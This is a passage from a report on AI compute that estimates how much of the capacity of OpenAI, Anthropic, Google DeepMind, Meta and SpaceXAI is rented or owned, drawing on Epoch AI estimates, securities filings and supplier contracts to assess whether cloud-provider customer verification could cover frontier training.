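Epoch AI then estimates which chips used that power. OpenAI mostly rents under contracts lasting several years, so older chips stay in its fleet as newer ones are added. Epoch AI assumes that the power OpenAI added each year went to the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time, after a delay of about one quarter for installation. Assuming a longer delay would lower the estimate of computing power, because the fleet would include fewer of the newer chips, which do more work per watt. A megawatt can power about 690 installed H100s. An installed GB200 uses about 2,090 watts but has the computing power of 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s provides the equivalent of about 1,210 H100s.

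OpenAI's fleet contained both generations, along with some older chips. Epoch AI's result implies an average of about 894 H100e per megawatt:

1,950 MW × 894 H100e per MW ≈ 1.74 million H100e.

Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times and each time draws every uncertain input at random from a range of plausible values. The published estimate is the median of the results, and the 90% range leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. For OpenAI, that range is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e. A separate model that starts from OpenAI's cloud spending gives a median of 1.64 million.

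### The estimates for the other four

For Anthropic, the calculation also starts from power, about 1.4 gigawatts, but the company's chip mix cannot be inferred from Nvidia's sales because it also uses Trainium chips and TPUs. Epoch AI assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 took about half of the power. Trainium2 provides 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 977 for the rest of the fleet. The average is about 865, which gives a total of 1.19 million H100e. The estimate changes little with the mix, falling from 1.3 million to 1.11 million as Trainium2's share of the power rises from 20% to 80%.

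Google DeepMind's estimate starts from what Google owns. Epoch AI assumes that about 69% of those chips were installed and running at the end of 2025, and that DeepMind's research and models used about 46% of the running chips:

4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million H100e.

The 46% is the weak part because it combines DeepMind's 35% of the Cloud half with a guess of 57% for the other half, which DeepMind shares with Google's advertising, search and other products. Epoch AI finds some support in Alphabet's accounts, where an expense line that mostly covers shared AI research came to $16.76 billion in 2025, nearly as much as OpenAI's entire research and development (R&D) spending of $19 billion. Even so, Epoch AI thinks DeepMind's share could plausibly be from a third to two-thirds.

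The estimate for Meta has the same weakness. Meta uses a large part of its chips to select posts and advertisements for users, and it does not disclose how many are left for Meta Superintelligence Labs. Epoch AI assumes about half, with a range it calls "vibe-sy". It then adds about 91,000 H100e of rented capacity, although it gives a 25% chance that none of the capacity in Meta's new cloud contracts was running yet.

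SpaceXAI is the easiest of the five to estimate. Its two Colossus sites near Memphis had at least 554,000 H100e, a figure based largely on company statements. Epoch AI adds about 61,000 for smaller sites and rented cloud capacity, for a total of 615,000. The detailed documentation gives a slightly higher median of 635,000 because it allows for the chance that the second phase of Colossus 2 was already partly running.

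### The renters' share

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developer | Main source of chips | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rented | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Parent company | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | Rented | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Parent company | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
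| SpaceXAI | Parent company | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to 6.13 million H100e. OpenAI and Anthropic have 2.93 million of that:

2.93 ÷ 6.13 ≈ 48%.

If both renters were at the bottom of their ranges and the other three developers at the top, the share would be 30%. With the renters at the top and the others at the bottom, it would be 64%. These extremes are not a confidence interval. Each developer has only about a 5% chance of falling beyond either end of its range, so all five are very unlikely to be that far out at once in the directions that move the share most.

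A more realistic range is narrower. If the errors in the five estimates were independent, the 90% range would be roughly 39% to 57%, and there would be about a one-in-three chance that OpenAI and Anthropic had more than half. But the errors are probably not fully independent. For example, if chips take longer to install than Epoch AI assumes, the figures for both DeepMind and Meta are too high.

The 48% is also based on counting each developer as either renting all its chips or owning all of them. Adding Meta's 91,000 rented H100e to the renters' total raises the share to 49%. Adding all of the 61,000 H100e that SpaceXAI has outside Colossus, some of which it may own, brings the share to 50%.

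The renters' share also depends on how one counts the chips that clouds use to run developers' models for the clouds' own customers. Epoch AI leaves Microsoft's capacity for running OpenAI's models out of OpenAI's total, because OpenAI does not pay for it or control it. It includes the equivalent capacity at Amazon, Google and Microsoft in Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for it. The capacity left out for OpenAI could be as much as a quarter of the size of OpenAI's own fleet, and including it at that size would raise the renters' share to 51%. Excluding the equivalent for Anthropic, about 10% of its total, would instead lower the share to 47%. Leaving both out makes more sense for a question about training, because the clouds use these chips to run finished models.

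### How much of this is training

All of these figures combine research, training and inference (running finished models for users). They measure the chips available to a developer, including idle ones.

OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference, which puts its R&D compute at roughly 0.9 million H100e at the end of the year. Anthropic spent more than half of its compute budget on research and training, so its figure was probably at least 0.6 million. Alphabet's accounts are weak evidence that DeepMind's was roughly 1 million. Epoch AI gives no such split for Meta or SpaceXAI. If both used all their compute for R&D, OpenAI and Anthropic had about 36% of the five developers' R&D capacity, and if both used half, about 45%.

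These numbers are rough, especially the one for DeepMind, but they suggest that the rental claim has less support when inference is excluded. Final training runs are only part of R&D, and the capacity data don't show whether renters and owners devote the same share of it to them.

The dataset also covers only five developers, all American. Epoch AI chose them because it believes they had the most compute, and it says a fuller version should include leading Chinese laboratories. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or capacity rented abroad. Adding their laboratories would therefore change a count of developers much more than a count of chips.

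### What changed in 2026

Epoch AI has no formal estimate for the end of 2026, but contracts signed during the year make the division between renters and owners less clear. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, about 280,000 H100e, along with part of Colossus 2. On the end-2025 figures, moving Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI to Anthropic would by itself raise the renters' share from 48% to 52%. Anthropic's spending also suggests a shift toward renting. Its compute and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with a cloud bill of $6.8 billion for all of 2025.

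The companies counted as owners are also renting more. Google agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX starting in October. *Meta Compute* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart, 2026) reports that Meta contracted for more than 5 gigawatts in the first half of the year. Only part of that total is rented compute, because it combines cloud capacity with colocation, in which a company puts its own machines in someone else's building. Tom's Hardware's *Meta reportedly plans to rent out its AI compute* cites a Bloomberg report that Meta is also building a cloud business to sell its excess capacity. If Meta does sell it, some of its chips will belong in a count of what hyperscalers rent out.

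Anthropic has also started buying chips, ordering $21 billion of Google's TPUv7s through Broadcom, which helps Google design them and sells them. Epoch AI expects about 1 gigawatt of these chips, or roughly 600,000, to reach Anthropic in 2026. At 2.3 H100e each, that is about 1.4 million H100e, more than Anthropic's estimated capacity at the end of 2025. Once they arrive, it will be wrong to assign every TPU to Google, as Epoch AI does, or to treat all of Anthropic's capacity as rented.

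It is less clear that Anthropic will legally own the chips. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has partnered with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, and that a first $35 billion of financing for Anthropic's gigawatt closed in June. Epoch AI thinks the chips are going to a data center that Fluidstack is developing with Anthropic, and calls the project's ownership structure complicated.

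## Developers that train on hardware their own company owns

If Anthropic ends up owning TPUs, it will join several developers that already train on their own company's chips. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI did their largest known training runs on chips they owned. Microsoft and Amazon also have teams that build models, though their business of renting chips to others is much larger. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI all changed their arrangements in 2026, and none of the three is now easy to classify as an owner.

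### Google DeepMind's share of Google's chips

Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, the AI chips it designs. Data Center Dynamics reported that Google trained the first Gemini models on two generations of TPU, TPUv4 and TPUv5e, in several data centers. Google's later disclosures are less detailed. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* states that Google used TPUs and describes their general advantages, but gives no chip count or location. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card, for a model from August 2026, refers readers to the previous model's card for hardware information. Google almost certainly owned the chips used to train Gemini 3 Pro, since no outside buyer is known to have received TPUs by the end of 2025.

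DeepMind shares Google's chips with other products and with cloud customers. In Alphabet (2026), chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi describes how the company divides its capacity. It first sets its spending on data centers and chips based on the demand it expects from its own products and from cloud customers. It then weighs the return it expects from each use and often reviews whether to reallocate. Google's own teams mostly use TPUs, which makes it easier to move capacity "to where it's needed".

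About half of Google's machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025, and on Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) Ashkenazi expected "just over half" in 2026. On Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025, every 200 running chips divide as follows:

| Use | Chips out of 200 | Does Google have an outside customer? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud: outside customers' other work | 65 | Yes |
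| Cloud: businesses' use of Gemini | 35 | Yes, but they are using a finished model |
| Internal: DeepMind's research and consumer use of Gemini | 57 | No customer for the research |
| Internal: search, advertising and other products | 43 | No customer for the computing |

Anthropic's training on Google's chips belongs in the first row of the table, and Google's training of Gemini belongs in the third. DeepMind doesn't buy the computing it trains on, so it doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI estimates that an hour of H100-equivalent computing costs DeepMind less than $1, under half the price of renting Nvidia chips from a cloud.

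The split between the last two rows is mostly guesswork. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimated that DeepMind's training took roughly 40% of Google's compute, or 80 of the 200 chips. With 100 chips serving the cloud business, that would leave 20 for search, advertising and consumer Gemini together, which seems too few. Epoch AI notes the conflict and adds that Google has not made clear whether its "half" refers to power, money or computing capacity.

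Accounts also differ on who gets Google's chips when there are too few. By June 2026 they were scarce enough that Google limited Meta's use of Gemini, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta*. In August SemiAnalysis concluded that Google Cloud had prevailed over the Gemini team in competing for capacity, according to 博阳 (2026) in *谷歌放弃AI三强前沿争霸*, an article for Tencent. EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens*, however, reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that DeepMind's frontier research gets computing capacity first, even if this reduces short-term cloud sales. Pichai knows the allocation and SemiAnalysis has to infer it, but a chief executive also has reasons to reassure researchers and investors, and Pichai gave no figure for the capacity assigned to research. Google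 can change the split by an internal decision, and outsiders may not learn of it for months.

Google has also started renting capacity. Pichai said it had leased some for short periods over the previous year to help certain customers, and its contract for SpaceX's chips was due to start in October. His remark suggests the leased chips were for Google's cloud business, so the leases are weak evidence that DeepMind trains on rented hardware. Google is also beginning to sell TPUs for use in customers' own buildings (Ghoshal 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). A developer that bought enough could train on them without being a Google Cloud customer.

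### xAI's move from Oracle to Memphis

xAI, which became SpaceXAI after SpaceX bought it, is the clearest case of a developer moving its main training runs out of the cloud. In 2024 it trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s that it rented from Oracle. That September it had five times as many chips running at Colossus 1, its own site in Memphis, Tennessee. The dates and chip counts below come from Epoch AI. Hopper is the Nvidia generation that includes the H100.

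| Date | Site | Chips added | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Oracle's cloud | 20,000 H100 | Rented |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 Hopper | Owned |
| By February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 Hopper | Owned |
| By the end of 2025 | Colossus 1 | 30,000 Blackwell | Owned |
| By October 2025 | Colossus 2 | 110,000 Blackwell | Owned |
| By April 2026 | Colossus 2 | 110,000 Blackwell | Owned |

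"Owned" is a slight simplification, because outside investors share the ownership of some of xAI's data centers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

Grok-2 was one of the seven runs that the fuller tally left open, and the Oracle cluster means it counts as rented. This raises the minimum rented share from 52% to 56% of runs, and from 26% to 28% of FLOP. If GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex do not count as separate runs, the minimum is now 52% of runs instead of 48%. Most runs were rented either way, provided that OpenAI, Google and Meta followed their usual practice. The FLOP share hardly changes because Grok-3, which xAI trained at Colossus, used about 15 times as much compute as Grok-2.

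Colossus also shows the limits of the argument that developers rent because building is too expensive. xAI spent about $6 billion on the site in 2024, and roughly 167,000 chips were running there by the end of that year. At $2 per chip-hour, the price Epoch AI uses for the Oracle cluster, renting that many would cost

167,000 × $2 × 8,760 hours ≈ $2.9 billion a year.

The capital cost was therefore about equal to two years' rent, not counting electricity and staff. Few companies can raise $6 billion in advance, but one that can has a financial reason to own the chips if it expects to use them for more than two years.

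xAI did not stop renting when Colossus opened. Epoch AI thinks there is a good chance that it kept the Oracle cluster through 2026, since large cloud contracts often run for several years. SpaceX's filing for its stock-market listing confirms that AI-related cloud spending was higher in 2025 than in 2024. Epoch AI's rough estimates are $300 million to $1 billion a year at the end of 2024 and $1 billion to $2 billion in 2025. Yet capacity outside Colossus, some of which xAI owned, fell from about 17% of its total at the end of 2024 to about 10% a year later. xAI was renting more than before while its own sites grew much faster.

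After SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100e in mid-2026, nearly all of it at Colossus 2. The team behind Cursor, a coding tool whose maker SpaceX acquired in 2026, may now also use that capacity, because it develops models with SpaceXAI.

### Meta starts to rent

Meta almost certainly owned the chips that trained its largest Llama models, which supports counting those runs as in-house. It trained the models before it signed any of its large rental deals, and it published more about the hardware than Google did for Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI reports 16,000 H100s for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model of 2024 and 32,000 for Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta never released. Meta also announced two clusters of 24,000 H100s each, and in late 2024 it built a cluster of 100,000 that it said would train frontier models.

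The deals began in the second half of 2025:

| Supplier | Reported value | Term | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $14.2 billion | To the end of 2031 | $2.3 billion |
| Google | $10 billion | Six years | $1.6 billion |
| Oracle (not officially confirmed) | $20 billion | Not reported | $3.3 billion, if six years |
| Nebius | $3 billion | Five years | $0.6 billion |

Together the contracts come to about $7.8 billion a year. At the $1.34 per H100e-hour that Epoch AI assumes for Meta's contracts, that would pay for about 660,000 H100e. Meta Superintelligence Labs had about 890,000 H100e of Meta's own chips at the end of 2025. If the lab received all of the rented capacity and its share of Meta's own chips stayed the same, it would be renting about 43% of its compute. The true share could be much lower, because Meta is still adding its own chips and may use rented ones for other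 purposes. It could also be higher, because Meta signed another deal with CoreWeave in April 2026.

Little of this capacity was running at first. CoreWeave had about $2 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and only two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, each accounted for more than 10% of it. Meta therefore paid CoreWeave at most $200 million that quarter, about a third of the contract's full rate. Meta could have trained its early-2026 models almost entirely on its own chips, but this is less safe to assume for later models as the contracts reach full size.

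Meta is also designing more of its own chips. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* describes a series meant mostly for recommendation systems and for running trained models, with one version for a mix of ranking and generative AI. These chips are unlikely to replace Nvidia's in Meta's largest training runs soon.

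### Microsoft's and Amazon's own models

Neither Microsoft nor Amazon had a model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of runs at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, so their own training does not affect the tallies. Epoch AI considers their labs much less advanced than Google's and Meta's and presumes they use much less compute, but this is a general impression. In a later article, Epoch AI acknowledged that the scale of their training efforts is largely unknown and could by now be large, given the size of the parent companies.

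Microsoft's newest chip, Maia 200, is designed for running finished models, so Microsoft probably trains on Nvidia chips. It may not own all of them. One customer, apparently Microsoft, accounted for 72% of the cloud provider CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. If Microsoft's model team trains on some of CoreWeave's chips, it is using rented hardware, and CoreWeave has a customer to verify. But CoreWeave may be unable to tell whether the user is Microsoft's own team or a company to which Microsoft has resold access.

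Amazon designs the Trainium chips that Anthropic uses and could train its own models on the ones Anthropic doesn't use. It had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026. If Anthropic used 58% of them, a share that Epoch AI finds plausible, about 590,000 remained for other customers and for Amazon itself. Those chips provide about 390,000 H100 equivalents, equal to a third of Anthropic's total capacity. Amazon's model team could use more than this, because Amazon also owns many Nvidia chips.

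### Could these companies report on themselves?

These companies also run clouds and already measure what outside customers use. A law could address the problem of in-house training by requiring them to measure their own laboratories' use in the same way and report it. Egan and Heim suggest something similar, that large technology companies keep records on themselves.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon are the three largest cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. SpaceX became a cloud provider only in 2026, and Meta would become one if the cloud business it is reportedly building opens. The fuller tally has six in-house runs, two each by Google, Meta and xAI, and only Google was running a cloud when it trained its models. A duty on cloud companies that also covered their internal use would therefore have reached two of the six runs, which account for about 6% of the six runs' combined FLOP. That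 share would be higher if Google disclosed the size of its newer models. Such a duty would now also cover SpaceXAI's future runs, but only because its parent rents out spare capacity.

Google could report how much computing power it uses. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reportedly spends an hour a week on the allocation of TPUs and sees usage by project and team. But a regulator would struggle to verify Google's figures, because only Google would hold the usage records. When a developer rents capacity, the supplier and the customer both have a financial reason to make sure the bill is right, and a regulator can compare their records.

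Meta both rents and owns chips, so the two can be compared directly. Using CoreWeave's accounts and no information from Meta, Epoch AI estimated that Meta was spending at most about $800 million a year there in early 2026, enough to rent roughly 68,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). For the chips Meta owns, Epoch AI had to guess how much the laboratory uses, and its 90% range runs from 531,000 to 1.52 million H100e. The CoreWeave figure covers only one supplier, but it comes from a separate company that answers to its own investors.

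A company reporting on itself would also have to decide what to include. Meta trains its recommendation systems, which use the same basic design as language models, on thousands of GPUs. Epoch AI could not clearly separate frontier AI from the rest of the business at Google or Meta. An outside supplier could report a customer's total chip-hours without making that distinction, but an internal report limited to "frontier training" would depend on the company's own definition.

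Self-reporting can still be informative when a false statement has legal consequences. SpaceX is the best documented of the three large owners, and Epoch AI attributes its relative confidence about Colossus partly to specific statements by what is now a public company. SpaceX reported about 1 gigawatt for the two sites together in its listing documents, a figure that outsiders can compare with satellite images. Such checks work for buildings and power, but they do not show how SpaceXAI divides the chips between training and serving users, or when one of its runs passes a FLOP threshold. An outside supplier could cut off a customer that broke the rules, but a regulator that wanted to stop a run at Colossus 2 would have to order SpaceX to stop its own work.

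## What securities filings show about OpenAI's and Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic went public in November 2026, so, like SpaceX, it had to describe its computing arrangements to investors. It has committed to spend at least $276 billion with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. That is 31% of its total compute and infrastructure commitments, but probably more than half of its commitments to companies that rent out capacity. Almost all of OpenAI's known commitments are to hyperscalers if Oracle counts as one, and a little over half are if it doesn't.

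### What a company has to disclose

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public files a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its main part is the prospectus, which investors read. The company must describe known obligations, such as purchase contracts and leases, that will require enough cash to matter to an investor. It must also file its most important contracts, though it can black out some terms. Accounting rules require it to report fixed purchase commitments, as well as large leases it has signed that have not yet started. Investors can sue over a false statement that matters to the value of the shares.

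This makes a filing better evidence than an announcement, which often gives a deal's maximum possible value. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, notes that Anthropic was earlier reported to have committed $200 billion to Google's cloud over five years, while the S-1 gives a minimum of about $114.5 billion over slightly more than seven years. The two figures may not cover the same agreements, but only the S-1 figure is an amount Anthropic has told investors it must pay.

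A filing is much weaker evidence about training, because Anthropic does not have to tell investors what it uses each supplier's chips for. It does disclose how compute spending is split between uses across the whole company. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of the $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts serving at $2.4 billion, or 27%, which is consistent with Downing's account. Kahn's figure for research compute, $9.7 billion, is larger than the whole bill and probably includes other costs.

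Neither figure is broken down by supplier, and Anthropic has software that assigns work to different chips and clouds, so the split could vary a lot between suppliers. Contract size is not a good guide either, because Anthropic's largest minimum commitment is to Google, but the company calls Amazon its primary training partner.

### Anthropic's commitments by supplier

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), made public on October 26 and amended on November 2 and 10, strongly supports the claim that Anthropic rents its compute. According to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, about 5% of what it spent on compute and infrastructure. It is also leasing the TPUs that come through Broadcom on five-year terms, so it probably won't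 own them during that period.

The table's figures come from several accounts of the filings. The amended minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft are from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and the SpaceX terms are from Zinner. The chip rent is from Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. The amounts for Nscale and Lambda, as of November 19, are from Patience, an industry analyst. The Akamai figure is from Cape Fear Advisors (2026), *Adding it Up*.

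| Supplier | Amount | Start | End or length | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's cloud | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 | July 2033 | Anthropic pays whether or not it uses the capacity |
| Amazon's cloud | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 | April 2036 | Same |
| Microsoft's cloud | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 | Mid-2033 | Same, except for capacity Microsoft fails to deliver |
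| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Signed May to October 2026 | Into 2029 | Either side can cancel from early 2027 |
| Chip leases, apparently with Broadcom | $125.2 billion before interest | Not reported | Five years | Not reported |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Not reported | Not reported | Nscale must find financing |
| Lambda | $34.9 billion | Not reported | Not reported | Anthropic may cancel, because Lambda missed a deadline |
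| Akamai | About $11.6 billion | Not reported | Seven years | Not reported |
| TPU capacity from Google and others | $125–150 billion (estimate) | 2028–2031 | Not reported | Depends on price, delivery and deployment |

AMD is also a supplier, but its amount is missing from these accounts.

The amounts changed quickly. *Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill* (Parekh, 2026) reports that a draft seen by the Wall Street Journal in October listed $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31 billion for Microsoft. The public filing a few days later put Google's minimum at $114.5 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the first amendment raised it to $121.3 billion within a week.

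### Why the published totals differ

News reports have put Anthropic's total commitments at between $542 billion and $895.4 billion. Most of the difference comes from what each total includes.

| Total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of signed contracts, plus the $125–150 billion estimate for TPU capacity |
| Up to $750 billion | About $450–475 billion of cloud contracts, plus chip leases and the later TPU capacity |
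| About $800 billion | A reading of the October filing as a whole |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases signed as of and after September 30, 2026 |

Forlini gives the lowest range and dates the $417 billion to December 31, 2025. That date must be wrong, because Global Data Center Hub reports $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases not yet started at the end of 2025, a total of about $105 billion.

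Kahn counts at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, including "at least" $389.9 billion from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. The $389.9 billion combines the October minimums for the first three with the full $120.5 billion for SpaceX. It is not a true minimum, because Anthropic can leave the SpaceX deal early. Adding $125 billion of chip rent and $150 billion for future TPUs to the $475 billion gives the $750 billion that Kahn reports as the upper limit. The Journal's draft has about the same total, with more for leases and less for cloud contracts.

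Anthropic's October filing left the total of its obligations blank. At the end of June, the company had $265.6 billion of purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, and it later added about $245 billion of obligations. These add up to about $832 billion, but the categories overlap, so the true total was lower. This is consistent with the "roughly $800b" given in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

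The November amendment replaced the blank with $895.4 billion. This is the best total because Anthropic calculated it and could remove the overlaps, but Anthropic may not have to pay all of it. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that $213.8 billion depends on conditions or can be cancelled. The total may also include only a small part of the SpaceX deal. Of the $69.8 billion due in the year to September 2027, Cape Fear Advisors assigns $45.8 billion to firm long-term contracts and $4.3 billion to conditional ones. The remaining $19.7 billion is close to what Anthropic would owe SpaceX before it could leave.

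The filing's table of obligations doesn't include the TPU estimate. If the $895.4 billion figure also excludes it, Anthropic's planned spending is more than $1 trillion.

### The hyperscalers' share of Anthropic's spending

Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for $276.2 billion of the total:

276.2 ÷ 895.4 ≈ 31%.

Adding the future TPU capacity to both numbers, and assuming that Google supplies all of it, raises the share to about 40%. Even so, this is not a fair test of the concentration claim, which concerns rented computing capacity. The $895.4 billion also includes buildings and electricity. A better comparison uses only the contracts with companies that rent out computing: the three clouds, SpaceX, Nscale, Lambda and Akamai. At the amounts in the table, these add up to $487.8 billion:

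276.2 ÷ 487.8 ≈ 57%.

The 57% share would rise to 68% without Nscale and Lambda, whose contracts are the least secure. It would be about 90% if Anthropic also left SpaceX as early as possible, after paying it about $20 billion more. But the 57% leaves out the chip leases, which provide computing capacity without buying it from a cloud. Counting their $125.2 billion as rented capacity lowers the share to 45%.

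The contracts also differ in length. Spread evenly over their terms, the three cloud minimums come to about $34 billion a year. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX would reach $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once SpaceX delivers everything. In early 2027, SpaceX could be receiving money at a higher rate than the average minimum for all three clouds combined, although Anthropic can spend more than its minimums.

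Anthropic does not publish its past spending by supplier. Its compute bill in 2025 was $7.3 billion. Its main suppliers that year were Amazon and Google, and neither the Microsoft contract nor the SpaceX deals had started. Nearly all of that year's compute spending probably went to hyperscalers.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill was $9.86 billion, of which $5.0 billion was for capacity under short-term commitments. In the same quarter, SpaceX earned $5.03 billion from a client it calls "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. The amounts are so close that SpaceX probably supplied nearly all of the short-term capacity. If it did, the hyperscalers received at most $4.9 billion, or 49% of the bill, and at most 73% of the bill for the first nine months of 2026.

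| Spending | Hyperscaler clouds' share |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Probably nearly all |
| January to September 2026 | At most 73% |
| July to September 2026 | At most 49% |
| Future contracts with companies that rent out computing | 57% |
| All future commitments | 31% |

These shares measure spending, and they overstate how much computing moved to SpaceX because Anthropic states that short-term capacity costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. If it cost 50% more, the hyperscalers' maximum share in the third quarter would be 59% of the computing, compared with 49% of the bill. Even then, a customer-verification duty limited to the hyperscalers would not have covered about two-fifths of the computing Anthropic rented, and it is unknown whether Anthropic used that part for training.

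### Suppliers that are also competitors

One reason Anthropic gives investors for using several suppliers is that its main cloud providers compete with it. Forlini quotes its warning that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" over Anthropic's. Anthropic also worries that these providers could learn about its business and compute needs by supplying it, and use that information to compete with it. Renting from others and leasing chips directly, an approach it calls Anthropic Direct, reduces its dependence on these providers.

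Companies list nearly every imaginable risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning alone is weak evidence that a supplier has put its own needs ahead of a customer's. But Anthropic was more specific in the draft that the Journal saw, reporting that it had sought more capacity than its large cloud partners were willing to provide. Anthropic was willing to pay a much higher price for $5 billion of short-term capacity, which suggests that the shortage was real. The shortage doesn't prove that the cloud providers held back capacity to hurt a competitor, since chips were scarce for everyone.

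The second worry matters for customer verification, which relies on usage records. Those records are a commercial risk for Anthropic when Google is the supplier. If a rule required only hyperscalers to keep more detailed records, developers would have another reason to rent from other providers.

Anthropic also relies on the same companies for financing. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more and Amazon up to $15 billion, with Amazon's money arriving as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* explains that Google also helps reassure the investors who pay for Anthropic's leased TPUs. At the end of September, Amazon valued its investment in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than twice the minimum Anthropic has promised to spend with it. Amazon therefore has more at stake in Anthropic's share price than in its cloud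 contract. This makes it a less independent source of records than an ordinary supplier, and it is the kind of close tie that worried Heim and colleagues.

### OpenAI, as its suppliers describe it

Suppliers' filings are less informative than the customer's own. US accounting rules require a company to report when one customer brings in 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer. For the largest clouds, even a huge contract may fall below that level. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with the 2026 filings of its suppliers, investors and hosts. Both sides named each other in only four of 18 relationships, those with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX. Alphabet, Google's parent, refers to Anthropic as "a private company". Akamai names Anthropic, whose contract is worth 39% of Akamai's revenue a year, but Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention Akamai. The two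 largest deals "never appear as a line", Cape Fear Advisors noted in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, so before the prospectus, anyone relying on suppliers' filings would have found the smaller deals more easily.

The evidence on OpenAI has the same problem. In June 2026 Parekh mentioned a rumor that OpenAI had filed for a stock-market listing or was about to, but outsiders cannot read a confidential filing until the company publishes it. The amounts below are those that OpenAI, its suppliers or the press had given by February 2026, and they may have changed since.

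| Supplier | Amount | Length | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion | About five years from 2027 | Press reports |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Not disclosed | Announcement by both companies, October 2025 |
| Amazon | $138 billion | $38 billion over seven years, $100 billion over eight | Announcements, November 2025 and February 2026 |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | Several contracts | CoreWeave's filings and announcements |
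| Google | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Press reports |

Microsoft's figure has the best support. In January 2026 the company told investors that customers had signed contracts for $625 billion of future business, and that about 45% of this, or about $281 billion, came from OpenAI. That is enough to cover the $250 billion and some older contracts. The largest figure, Oracle's, is less certain because the company did not name the customer when it disclosed a cloud contract worth more than $30 billion a year in mid-2025. The press identified the customer as OpenAI.

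The four amounts add up to about $710 billion. Hyperscalers account for 97% of this if Oracle counts as one and 55% if it doesn't, so for OpenAI the concentration claim depends mostly on how Oracle is classified. A regulator could easily cover Oracle either way by naming it in the rule. The total excludes OpenAI's agreements with chip makers, which the companies announced mainly in gigawatts.

OpenAI's past spending was at least as concentrated. Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider until January 2025. CoreWeave's 2025 revenue was about $5.1 billion, and 72% of that apparently came from Microsoft. That would leave at most $1.4 billion from all other customers, including OpenAI, so CoreWeave received at most about 9% of OpenAI's cloud bill of roughly $16 billion. But some of what OpenAI paid Microsoft may have been for machines that Microsoft leases from CoreWeave.

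## Leases and site records for campuses built for one AI developer

OpenAI and Anthropic also lease whole campuses that other companies build for them. Satellite images and permits let outsiders estimate the size of such a campus, but seldom show whose models run there. Published lease terms are more informative. They show that another company owns the buildings and usually the chips, so the developer is still renting. But the supplier may be a landlord or a financing company that cannot see what the chips are used for.

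### From cooling equipment to computing capacity

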